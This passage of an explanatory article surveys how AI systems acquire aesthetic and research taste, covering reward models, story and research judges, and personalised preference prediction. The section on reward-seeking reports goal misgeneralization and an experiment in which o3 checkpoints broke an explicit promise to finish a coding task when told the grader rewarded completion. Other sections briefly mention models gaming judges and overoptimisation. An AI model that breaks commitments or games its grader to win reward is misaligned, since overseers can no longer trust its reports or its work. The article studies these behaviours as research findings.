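# Aesthetic preferences and drives toward novel work in AI systems

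## What taste, preference and drive mean for a trained system

Aesthetic preferences in AI systems are a trained model's tendencies to choose some styles, forms or ideas over others when there is no correct answer. Researchers study them mostly in language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which now write fiction, propose research and grade other models' work. The subject connects machine learning to the old question in aesthetics of whether taste has a standard. Much of the interest is in whether training could give a system a lasting pull toward work that is both new and good.

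Suppose someone gives a language model two openings for a short story. In one, a woman inherits her aunt's house by the sea and finds a locked drawer. The other is the minutes of a parish council meeting at which one member has been dead since item two. The model must name one opening on the first line of its reply and then write the next five hundred words of that story. Over twenty runs, with the order shuffled, it picks the council minutes nineteen times.

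A model that regularly chooses one story opening over another has a preference, meaning a disposition to choose one thing over another, whatever the model feels, if it feels anything. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) use the word in this sense in *AI Revealed Preferences*, so they can measure preferences in twenty models without first settling whether any of them is conscious. Neither opening is correct, so the preference is aesthetic, which means it concerns style, form or beauty. It is a revealed preference rather than a stated one because the model has to write the story, not just name the opening it would choose. Wang and colleagues' experiments follow the same pattern of choosing and then doing. The model has little at stake, however, since economists can offer people money but the model can gain or lose only the task.

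Taste is the ability to tell better work from worse where no rule or test settles it. A model could pick a story written as council minutes every time and still be unable to tell a deft version from a laboured one. Novelty is difference from what has come before, so it depends on the comparison set. A story written as minutes looks new next to family sagas and much less so next to experimental fiction. A drive is a preference that also operates unprompted. A model with a drive toward odd forms would turn to them when asked simply for a story, and would show the same leaning in other kinds of work.

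### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers feed it a large amount of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The model writes by drawing a token from its probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating.

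The result is a base model, which makes a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, executive orders and stray web text. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, replies with two short sentences. A base model shown the two story openings might well add a third.

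Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. OpenAI set the pattern with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first train the model on questions paired with good answers, still by predicting the next token. Then people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these judgments to train a reward model, which is usually a language model modified to output a single number instead of text. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts.

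In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty that grows as the assistant drifts from its starting point limits this change, because the reward model only approximates human judgement.

Current pipelines are longer. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Amazon with eight stages. Where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, the reward comes from that check. Training on preferences about open-ended quality comes last because a judge of such quality is the easiest to game. This last stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%. Another developer's official assistant, built from the same base model, reached 60.3%. How well a model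 writes stories therefore depends a good deal on its post-training, even when the pretraining is the same.

### Turning verdicts into scores

Lambert asked two assistants for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and prints the results side by side. No answer key could rank them, yet most readers could pick one. The Bradley-Terry rule, the usual basis for reward models, converts such picks into scores. If poem A has score a and poem B has score b, the probability that a judge prefers A is

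P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

When two poems have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring poem about a 73% chance, and a two-point gap about 88%. During training, the penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The penalty is about 0.31 if the chosen poem scored one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored one point lower. Over many thousands of comparisons, these penalties push the scores toward agreement with the judges.

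Under this rule, only the differences between scores matter. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, so a high score ranks one poem above others but doesn't show that any of them is good. The rule also puts all work on a single scale. If half the readers love rhyme and half detest it, a rhymed and an unrhymed poem get the same score, just as they would if nobody cared about rhyme. Lambert criticizes reward models more generally for compressing many dimensions of liking into one number.

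Elo ratings, used in chess, follow the same rule on a different scale. Multiplying a Bradley-Terry score by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts it to Elo points. The gap that gives a 73% chance of being chosen becomes 174 points, and a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Wang and colleagues apply this scale to models' own choices, where a gap of 600 points between two kinds of task means that a model picks the favoured kind about 97% of the time.

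### Predicting, producing and preferring

A model may be good at predicting which story openings readers will like, may have been trained to write such openings, and may prefer them itself. People who talk about AI taste often conflate these, but a model could have the first two traits without the third, just as a film distributor can know which films will sell and commission them but prefer to watch others.

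In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) train one model, Scientific Judge, to predict which of two papers has drawn more citations, and another, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas that Scientific Judge ranks highly. They define scientific taste as the two abilities together, judging and producing. This definition leaves out preference, because it doesn't depend on what Scientific Thinker would work on given a free choice.

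Each claim needs different evidence. Prediction is the easiest to check. Researchers hold back some human verdicts and count how many the model predicts correctly. Readers can check production by comparing the model's work before and after training. To test preference, researchers need to let the model choose between real alternatives and then do what it chose, preferably with no reader's approval at stake. A habit of writing council minutes is not enough to establish a preference, because it shows only what the model does when nobody offers it an alternative.

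### Why a model need not seek its reward

A system trained on a reward does not necessarily end up pursuing the reward. The reward is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the system's parameters. These adjustments strengthen whatever internal processes led to the high-scoring output, and quite different processes can produce such output.

In the standard demonstration, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent playing a video game earned its reward by collecting a coin, which lay at the end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the end of the level. The reward was not at fault because, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin.

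A model that learns to write from readers' scores could go wrong in the same way. If readers rewarded surprising stories, and the surprising ones in the training set also happened to be short, the model might learn to prefer short stories. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe another problem with human scores in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. For example, readers may give a vivid first line a high score because it promises a good story. A model trained on those scores could learn to write vivid first lines without learning to write the good stories they promise.

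A model could still pursue reward. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* sets a demanding test for calling a model a "reward optimizer". The model must reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, it must give up the pizza to get the reward.

More recent evidence shows that reinforcement learning can move language models some way in that direction. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took saved intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's output. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and the other described one that rewarded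 honesty. The copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% after learning that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

Beliefs about the judge came to matter much more as training went on. The experiment does not meet Turner's test, because the model that broke its promise still finished the task. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking when it pursues approval as a means to some other end, so the result does not show whether o3 treated approval as an end in itself. The finding still makes aesthetic preferences harder to identify, because a model that prefers inventive stories and a model that writes whatever it expects the grader to like will write the same stories as long as the grader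 likes invention.

### What "intrinsic" means in reinforcement learning

The coin and the readers' scores are extrinsic rewards, which are set from outside the system and measure success at a task. An intrinsic reward is computed from the system's own state, such as its surprise or how much it has just learned. Designers often use both. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the common arrangement as a weighted sum, with a coefficient between 0 and 1 that sets the balance.

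The word "intrinsic" comes from psychology, where it has a stronger meaning. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004) explains that psychologists call behaviour intrinsically motivated when people engage in it for its own sake. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) gives the usual example of a student who does mathematics homework out of interest while a classmate does it for the grade. The same survey warns against equating "intrinsic" with "internal", because the distinction depends on why an animal acts, not on where the signal comes from. An animal that searches for food because it is hungry has an extrinsic motive, even though the hunger arises inside it.

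When a machine's reward is called intrinsic, we learn where a number comes from but rather little about why the machine acts. A designer writes the formula for surprise and chooses its weight, often because an agent that explores will do better at the real task later. Training adds the surprise score to the task score and adjusts the parameters based on the total. As with the coin, the agent may learn to seek something that merely accompanied surprise during training. Or it may stop exploring once the bonus ends, whereas a person who writes for the sake of writing, in the ordinary sense, carries on without pay.

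Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, call the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic reward signals "murky and controversial". From an evolutionary standpoint, they find a continuum with no hard line between the two. If they are right, labelling a reward "intrinsic" does not by itself show that a system has a drive toward novelty. Whether it has one depends on what it chooses after training.

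### Four kinds of stability

A lasting preference has to be stable, and "stable" can mean at least four things. The most basic is stability across wordings, which means the model should still pick the council minutes when someone rephrases the question or swaps the two openings. Many models are inconsistent even here. Wang and colleagues found that an option's position on the page had a large effect on the choice in several of the models they tested. They randomised the order and estimated this bias separately to remove it from the scores.

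Stability across situations is a stricter requirement. A preference seen in chat may vanish when the model is working as an agent with tools, or when the work is a research plan instead of a story. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs, and aesthetic preferences should be treated with the same caution.

A preference may also be unstable under strong optimisation. A reward model may rank ordinary stories sensibly but score the strange ones wrongly when training pushes hard for a high score and produces them. Overoptimisation is training so hard against an imperfect judge that the judge's score rises while real quality falls. Narrowing, also called mode collapse, is the loss of variety in a model's outputs after post-training. Even a model with a taste for novelty could narrow, by settling on one surprising form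 and repeating it for everyone.

Finally, a preference may not survive later training. Each stage of the Amazon pipeline changes the same parameters as the stages before it, and Chang and colleagues say that their ordering does not protect earlier gains. A model could therefore give the same answer under every rewording and still lose the preference during later coding practice. A preference can also spread further than intended. The extreme case is emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of examples.

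### Whose verdict sets the standard

This kind of training relies on human judgments throughout, and philosophers have long disagreed about how much weight such judgments deserve. Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*) sets out the sceptical position and then opposes it. On that view, an opinion about a matter of fact can be wrong because it refers to something beyond itself, but a sentiment does not. A thousand different sentiments about one poem may therefore all be right, and arguing about them is as pointless as arguing about what tastes sweet or bitter.

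Hume replies that nobody holds to this in practice. Anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton would look ridiculous. He adds that some people perceive more than others, and illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. One detects leather and the other iron, and the company laughs at both until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather thong. Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of critics who have this delicacy, together with good sense, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. Later writers have often objected that the argument is circular, since it seems to take good art to identify good judges. Hume holds that we can argue about who the good judges are as we would about any other question of fact, and that rules drawn from long-admired works can confirm a critic's judgment as the key confirmed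 the tasters'.

Even so, Hume allows that people can differ without anyone being at fault. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, for example. Choosing between the locked drawer and the council minutes is probably a matter of aesthetic preference in this sense, while telling good council minutes from bad ones takes taste.

Others see taste chiefly as social standing. In *Why We Like Things*, Nguyen (2026) recalls a technology startup where the senior designers wore Issey Miyake and their colleagues trusted them as much for their taste as for their work. Having good taste there meant having more taste than other people. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby, whom Nguyen interviewed, points out that language models already absorb judgements of taste from sources such as the literary criticism in their training data and people's ratings of their answers.

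These views lead to different advice about choosing judges. On Hume's view, a developer should find practised and unprejudiced readers and combine their verdicts. The developer has to do this screening before fitting a Bradley-Terry model, because the fit uses whatever verdicts are supplied. If taste is wholly personal, pooling verdicts makes little sense and each user needs a separate reward model. If taste is mostly a matter of social rank, a reward model learns the conventions of the group that supplied the ratings, and testing it on more ratings from the same group will not expose the problem.

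## Learning to judge writing and art from human verdicts

To train a judge of writing, a developer needs many human verdicts, and votes are the easiest to collect. On Reddit's r/WritingPrompts forum, one user posts a premise, others reply with short stories, and readers upvote the stories they like. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) used these votes to build *LitBench*, which has 43,827 pairs of stories for training judges and another 2,480 pairs for testing them. In each pair, the story with more upvotes counts as the one readers preferred.

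### From upvotes to a judge

Raw vote counts can mislead because stories posted early have more time to collect votes, and longer stories tend to win. Fein and colleagues kept a pair only if the story with more votes was posted later. They dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs whose vote totals differed by less than 25%. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

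This cleaning mattered more than the number of pairs. The researchers also trained small judges on less thoroughly cleaned versions of the data and tested them on the cleaned pairs. With 395,000 pairs and no rule about posting times, agreement with readers levelled off at 65%. With about a million pairs and no correction for length, agreement levelled off at 70%, and the judge usually picked the longer story.

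Fein and colleagues built the best judge by training an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama as a Bradley-Terry reward model. They tested it on pairs of stories that Reddit users had posted after all the training stories. It gave the readers' choice the higher score in 78% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. A second design, in which the model picks story A or story B instead of scoring each one, did about as well.

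Most of that skill came from training on the votes. A Llama model of the same size, asked to choose without that training, agreed with readers 58% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model the researchers tried, reached 73%, also without training on the votes.

Fein and colleagues also read fifty of the pairs themselves. The winners often had a twist or a surprising joke. In one, a tyrant queen defeats her opponents with absurd politeness. Many of the losers were dry or hard to follow, and one science-fiction story had far too many characters for its length. The losers rarely had worse grammar than the winners.

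### Pairs with no mistakes to find

If the worse text in each pair contains mistakes, a judge without taste can do better than chance by detecting them. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that shortcut in *Beyond Correctness*. Two creative-writing instructors drafted tasks in 51 categories, from poetry to product manuals, and twenty language models wrote five responses to each. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the responses for errors or for ignoring the task. Eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the rest from 0 (unusable) to 3 (good enough to publish).

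The researchers kept a pair if at least two of its three annotators favoured the same response and the scores differed by a point or more. They tested 21 judges on the remaining 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs. The table gives the average agreement with the annotators for each type of judge, followed by the range across models.

| Type of judge | Models | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
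| Reward models that output only a score | 4 | 52% (47–63%) | 53% (51–56%) |
| Reward models that reason before choosing | 3 | 67% (57–82%) | 62% (50–73%) |
| General models asked for a verdict | 14 | 55% (46–69%) | 52% (42–63%) |

Reward models that output only a score, the usual kind in post-training, did little better than chance here. On RewardBench, a standard test full of factual errors and unsafe answers, reward models get up to 95% right. Ying and colleagues conclude that such models have mostly learned to detect errors. That seems broadly right, although one of the four reached 63% in English, far too high to be luck over 1,200 pairs. Two others have identical printed English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error, so the average for the four is uncertain.

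The three reward models that reason first averaged about 65% across six results. The paper's abstract credits such models with 81.8%, but only one model earned that score, and in only one language. Two of the three are the same size and both write out their reasoning, yet one got 82% in English and the other 57%, so something besides reasoning must explain the difference. General models built for extended reasoning did no better than the other general models. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the annotators on 48% of English pairs, while Doubao 1.5 Pro, a ByteDance model without that feature, agreed on 69%.

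LitBench is a cleaner comparison, because Fein and colleagues trained judges on the same pairs with and without written reasoning. Reasoning lowered agreement with readers from 78% to 72%. The judge had learned to reason from explanations by GPT-4.1, which agreed with readers only 70% of the time, so better explanations might have done less harm. Still, neither study provides much evidence that reasoning by itself improves judgments of style.

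Agreement with the annotators also varied widely by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched them on 80% of Chinese fiction pairs and 45% of Chinese promotional ones. The largest differences deserve less weight because they are based on very few pairs. On Chinese poetry, one reward model scored 18.2% and another 81.8%, which is consistent with two and nine correct answers out of only eleven pairs. Thirteen of the fourteen general models scored below 50% on English scripts, but they all judged the same set of about two dozen pairs.

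On the Chinese pairs, o3 agreed with the annotators only 42% of the time, which is too low to be chance across 600 pairs. Unless the order of the texts skewed its answers, o3 has a consistent preference that tends to oppose the annotators'.

Ying and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two languages. They suspect that the gaps they did see come from each model's training data. The English and Chinese sets had different tasks and different annotators, so the study can't show much about how taste differs between cultures. It also can't show much about how individuals differ, because the annotators had eight hours of training, including fifty practice examples with agreed answers, and the selection rule removed pairs on which they had no majority. The judges had to predict something close to Hume's standard, the joint verdict of practised critics, and most of them could not.

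### Judging by written rubric

Another approach is to use a rubric, a list of criteria that are each marked separately. Writing teachers have long used rubrics. *Art or Artifice* (2023) describes one for fiction with nine elements, including narrative voice, dialogue and plot. Several creative-writing professors reviewed the rubric. The paper also describes the Consensual Assessment Technique, in which people rate a poem or story without set criteria.

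In several recent systems, language models both write the rubric and apply it. The critic model in *UniCreative* (2026) reads each request, identifies the genre and writes five criteria for it. These might include plot structure and character development for a novel, or emotional impact and aesthetic appeal for a poem. The judge in *Writer-R1* (2026) gives each rubric item a whole-number score, with comments on strengths and possible improvements.

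*EvoRubric* (2026) adds a checker that removes unsuitable criteria. Its instructions list "beautiful prose" and "captivating style" as examples of criteria too subjective to measure. The rule is reasonable, since a judge can't verify that a story is beautiful in the same way it can verify that the story mentions a police officer. But a story can meet every verifiable criterion and still be dull. UniCreative keeps aesthetic appeal as a criterion, but its rubric only names the quality, so the model still has to decide whether a given poem has it, using whatever standard it learned in training.

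The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, uses rubrics. For tasks with no checkable answer, such as creative writing, its K2 model writes several responses and compares them in pairs. Some of the rubrics set out Moonshot's general values for an assistant, some are meant to stop the model from gaming the score, and Moonshot's staff wrote others for particular kinds of request. According to a summary by the cloud company DigitalOcean, the general rubrics cover clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity, while the rules against gaming forbid opening with praise or adding justifications. These criteria sound more like standards for a helpful assistant than for a good story. K2 can also weigh many of the rubrics against its own prior leanings, so a good part of the verdict comes from the model itself.

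K2 first learned to judge from preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot keeps updating the judge on tasks with checkable answers, expecting accuracy there to carry over to subjective tasks. One result from Ying and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because a reward model that Nvidia built for mathematics matched the annotators on only 53.5% of Chinese pairs. But K2's judge has much broader training than Nvidia's model, so the result is only weak evidence about K2's judge.

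Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a fuller account from Alibaba in *Writing-Zero*. Their judge reads two responses, writes principles for comparing them, writes a critique, and then scores each response from 0 to 10. Training rewarded the judge when it gave the higher score to the response people had preferred. To get it started, the researchers collected sample critiques from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showing it 1,000 pairs in both orders. Claude favoured whichever text came first about 60% of the time, so they kept only the pairs it judged correctly in both orders, which left 500.

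The finished judge agreed with people on 57.5% of creative-writing pairs. A score-only reward model that Jia and colleagues trained on much more data agreed on 64.7%. Two public reward models that score about 95% on RewardBench agreed on only 56% to 57%, a drop similar to the one Ying and colleagues found.

The rubric judge was still useful for training. On 166 requests, people rated the trained model's writing better than its earlier attempts 47 times, worse 13 times and equal 106 times. The trained model also beat a model trained with the more accurate judge 28 times, lost 18 times and tied 120 times, though a lead that small could be luck and the two training runs used different algorithms.

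### One score for many readers

All of these judges apply one standard to everybody. The independent writer Gwern Branwen (2024) argues in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* that this is a basic mistake. In Branwen's view, "preference learning" hardly learns preferences, because it predicts mass popularity and treats disagreement between people as noise. The result sells well but doesn't serve people with more particular tastes.

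Pooling can go wrong even when every verdict is sincere. Suppose one reader's favourite is a ghost story, another's is a farce and a third's is an elegy, and all three have the same second choice, a pleasant story about a family dinner. The dinner story beats each favourite by two votes to one, because only the reader who prefers that favourite votes against the dinner story. If the three favourites split the votes evenly among themselves, a Bradley-Terry model gives each of them a score of 0 and the dinner story a score of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training on these scores would push an assistant toward dinner stories, although no reader liked the dinner story best.

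Hiring better judges would not help here, since three excellent critics could have the same three favourites. A developer would see only that no verdict was unanimous.

Branwen points to a well-known paper on training from comparisons, which measured disagreement between people as high as 35% on a simple summarising task. The authors took this as a reason to let language models stand in for people. Some arithmetic gives an idea of what is at stake. If every pair divided people in the same proportion, a 35% chance that two people disagree would mean that about 77% side with the majority. No single pooled judge, however good, could then match an individual's choices more than about 77% of the time. (LitBench's 78% isn't subject to this limit, because Fein and colleagues compared their judge with vote totals.)

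The harm done by pooling people's verdicts depends on how much their tastes differ. Fein and colleagues think that tastes converge a good deal. They cite a classic study in which expert writers largely agreed in their rankings of poetry and prose, and another which found that writing programmes at different universities assign strikingly similar books. The reading lists are weak evidence, since teachers may copy one another, but the agreement among experts is stronger. Almost everyone also agrees on some points. Few readers enjoy losing track of the characters, for example, and pooling votes on a question like that just averages out the careless ones. Branwen's objection is strongest when the choice is between good stories of different kinds.

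### Predicting one person's ratings

An obvious response is to train a judge for each person. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (May 2026), Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi tried this with photographs. Thirty people in their twenties, 25 of them men, each rated 300 photos from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. Each then answered 35 questions from a chat system about what they liked in pictures and elsewhere. The researchers set aside 45 photos per person for testing.

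Their system uses an image network that first learns the average ratings of a large population and then adjusts to the one person's ratings. A language model is given the interview and the photos with the largest prediction errors, and it generates descriptions that might explain the person's taste. Another language model scores how well each description fits each photo, and a final model combines these scores with the network's prediction.

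On the test photos, the system's predictions were off by 0.549 points on average, against 0.561 for the image network alone, a small but statistically significant difference. The difference was larger for the 59 photos that people had given a full 5, where the system cut the error by 21% on average. The interview contributed very little to accuracy, since removing it raised the overall error only from 0.549 to 0.552. Abe and colleagues call it crucial because without it the system no longer beat the network by a statistically significant margin.

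Participants also tried to predict one another's ratings. Each studied 255 ratings by another person and a summary of that person's interview, then guessed how that person had rated the 45 test photos. Each participant did this for five people. For 22 of the 30 participants, the system was more accurate than the best of the five human guessers. The image network alone also beat the best guesser in 22 cases, so the interviews contributed little to the system's advantage over people. The guessers' errors tended to lean toward their own ratings, perhaps because they could not fully set aside their own taste.

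More surprisingly, the system's predictions were closer to people's original ratings of the test photos than the same people's re-ratings at least two weeks later. Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture someone's taste at a given moment better than that person's future self. A simpler explanation is that ratings vary randomly. The gap between two ratings includes the random variation in both, while the gap between a prediction and a rating includes the variation in only one. If this variation is normally distributed and equally large both times, a perfect predictor of someone's settled taste would have an average error about 29% smaller than that of the person's second rating. A good predictor should therefore be more accurate than a re-rating, even if it has no information about the person that the person lacks.

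The study supports Branwen's central point. The average rating of the other 29 participants predicted a person's ratings less accurately than most of the AI systems did, and it beat the best human guesser in only 8 cases. But pooled verdicts were still useful, since the image network learned the population's average before it learned any one person's taste, and averaging does harm mainly when training stops at the average.

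Doing the same for fiction would be much harder. Stories in LitBench's test set average 550 words, so a reader who rated 255 of them would have to read about 140,000 words, the length of a long novel. People can judge pictures at a glance, which may be why image generators were the first to adapt to personal taste. Branwen tried Midjourney's personalisation feature and, in *Midjourney Personalization Flaws*, calls it noisy and crude but worth using. In a later essay, *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, he credits it with helping to produce illustrations that avoid the generic look of AI images. This is one user's experience, but Branwen is a severe critic of the pooled approach.

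### Taste or a forecast of votes

LitBench's best judge was trained on Reddit votes, and its 78% score measures how well it predicts other votes of the same kind. The researchers tried six prompts with the general models, and in three of them they asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit. They kept the prompt that gave the highest agreement for each model family. Votes also depend on more than quality. Fein and colleagues note that people upvote partly for social reasons, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

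Fein and colleagues also tested whether the trained judge works on stories that never appeared on Reddit. They generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts with two OpenAI models, had the judge rank them, and showed its highest- and lowest-ranked stories to 46 paid readers in the US and UK. The readers preferred the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked story 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on this test. The judge's training therefore carried over to new stories and new readers, but only weakly. The readers' votes put the two stories a third of a point apart on the Bradley-Terry scale, which is a small gap between the best and worst of 64.

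Part of the shortfall may come from the stories themselves, if models write so similarly that readers have little reason to prefer one story over another. In a marketing study, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann had 678 creative professionals make 11,012 comparisons between language models' ideas for well-known brands. The highest-rated model beat the lowest only about 61% of the time. When even professionals have such weak preferences, no judge can predict them very reliably.

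Judges that work well on their own tests can also disagree with each other. In *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model to flatter users less and used LitBench's judge to compare its stories with the original model's. The new model won 88.2% of the time. On a different writing benchmark, scored by a commercial model, it got 42.0, only slightly above the original's 40.2. A small but consistent improvement could explain both results. However, a model they trained with an older method won only 68.75% of its comparisons and scored higher, 42.6, on the other benchmark. The two judges rank the methods in opposite orders, so at least one is measuring something other than how good the stories are.

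A judge that agrees with Reddit readers 78% of the time has learned what they tend to reward. Some of that is taste, but some is probably just what is popular on Reddit. The readers mark down muddled stories and enjoy a well-made twist, and a judge has to pick up on those features to predict their votes. More Reddit pairs won't separate taste from popularity, because in most of them the two favor the same story. Pairs in which experienced readers prefer the story with fewer votes would be more informative.

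## Learning to judge which research is worth doing

Research is a useful test of taste because later work partly shows which ideas were worth pursuing. A story's later reputation is mostly more opinion, but an experiment can fail, a proof can turn out to have a gap, and other researchers can build on a result or ignore it. This check is slow, and most ideas never get checked because nobody tries them.

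Research taste covers at least two skills, and a researcher can be strong at one and weak at the other. In *TastyBench*, a post from December 2025, Parv Mahajan and colleagues distinguish choosing which problems to work on from tactical taste, their term for designing good experiments and interpreting the results.

Peer reviewers judge a paper at submission, while citations accumulate for years afterwards. *IdeaReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of research ideas, combines several such signals because any one of them can introduce a systematic bias. Reviews and citations measure finished papers rather than the ideas behind them. In a pilot on 200 cases, the idea ranked first by its paper's outcomes was also people's first choice 84.5% of the time.

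### A judge trained on citations

Tong and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from community feedback. It takes its judgments from citations, which scientists produce anyway, so nobody has to pay raters. From 2.1 million preprints posted through 2024, the researchers paired papers from the same narrow field and about the same date. They kept a pair only if the more-cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own citation count. That left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

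Scientific Judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which one has more citations. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model makes eight attempts at each pair, and training makes responses like those that scored above the group's average more likely.

In testing, the model judged each pair of papers in both orders and was counted correct only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always picking the first paper would score zero. The table shows results for the larger of two judges built from Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

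| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out papers from the same period | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Physics papers, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with no special training, scored 81.6% on the first test, so the trained judge is only slightly ahead of a strong general model. The result on 2025 papers is more impressive, because accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.4% on papers that appeared after Qwen3's release, which the model can't have memorised.

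Other rows deserve less weight. The biology gain is only nine pairs out of 160. The review-score test used only submissions from the top and bottom tenth of their year, typically about six points apart on a ten-point scale, so the judge mostly had to tell very good submissions from very bad ones.

### Ideas trained against the judge

Scientific Thinker, the idea generator, reads the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. It produces eight candidates, and the smaller Scientific Judge compares every pair. Each candidate's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins.

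Tong and colleagues then had three other language models choose between the trained generator's ideas and those of the same model before training. The larger trained version won 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% when the starting papers came from later months. It beat GPT-5.2 in 61% of comparisons but Gemini 3 Pro in only 43%.

Like the training judge, the three raters had to predict which idea would collect more citations, so the win rate shows that other models tend to agree with Scientific Judge's forecasts. Nobody carried out any of the ideas. The researchers also trained a generator against a judge that had no training on the citation data, and that generator still won 73.0% of its comparisons. The main generator won 81.5%, so only 8.5 of its 31.5 points above an even split depended on the judge's training. The rest came from optimising against a general model's guess about what gets cited.

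### Whether citations reward fashion

An obvious objection is that citations measure popularity. A competent paper on a crowded topic has thousands of potential citers, while a brilliant one on a neglected topic may have twenty. Scientific Judge's reasoning suggests that it has learned to predict popularity. In one printed example, it correctly chooses between a paper on a training algorithm and one on generating training data, but its reasoning includes "citation momentum" and how quickly each topic is likely to date, which are factors someone would use to forecast popularity.

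Tong and colleagues answer part of the objection. They built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same subfield and quarter, so a famous name or university could hardly explain the difference. Another 245 pairs matched papers on very similar topics. Training improved both Qwen3 judges on both sets, by 8.3 to 11.8 points. The judges must therefore be using something besides prestige and broad subject. They could still be favouring fashionable methods, since two papers on the same topic can use different techniques.

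Timing is a harder problem. Suppose one paper gets 40 citations in its first year and 5 a year after that, while another gets 5 in its first year and 15 a year after that. The first leads by 35 after one year, but the second leads by 65 to 60 after five years, and its lead keeps growing. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its expected citations over an unlimited future, so the second paper is better by that measure, but a label based on early citations would rank the first higher. Their 2025 test papers were only about seven to nineteen months old when citations were counted. Many of the training papers had been out much longer, so their labels are more trustworthy.

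The researchers acknowledge that citations can miss delayed impact. Mahajan and colleagues, who measured taste by how fast papers gather citations, also suspected that their measure was flawed. Such flaws probably matter more for the generator than for the judge. A judge that favours busy topics will misrank some papers, but a generator trained to score well with that judge has an incentive to propose work on those topics, and no part of its reward favours work that differs from earlier work.

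### Learning one researcher's taste

Citations also combine the judgments of people who disagree. When Anthropic, the company behind Claude, built a benchmark of AI safety proposals called TASTE, experienced researchers' initial ratings agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion and the removal of less confident ratings. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with the labels on the final 92 pairs of proposals 77% of the time. Its Fable 5 model agreed with them 60% of the time.

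Two methods from late 2026 try to learn one person's taste instead, as others have done for photographs. For *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 400 real requests for research ideas and had five language models answer each one. Two PhD researchers each rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2. The team then trained a separate reward model for each researcher to predict that researcher's ratings and the ranking of the five ideas within each request.

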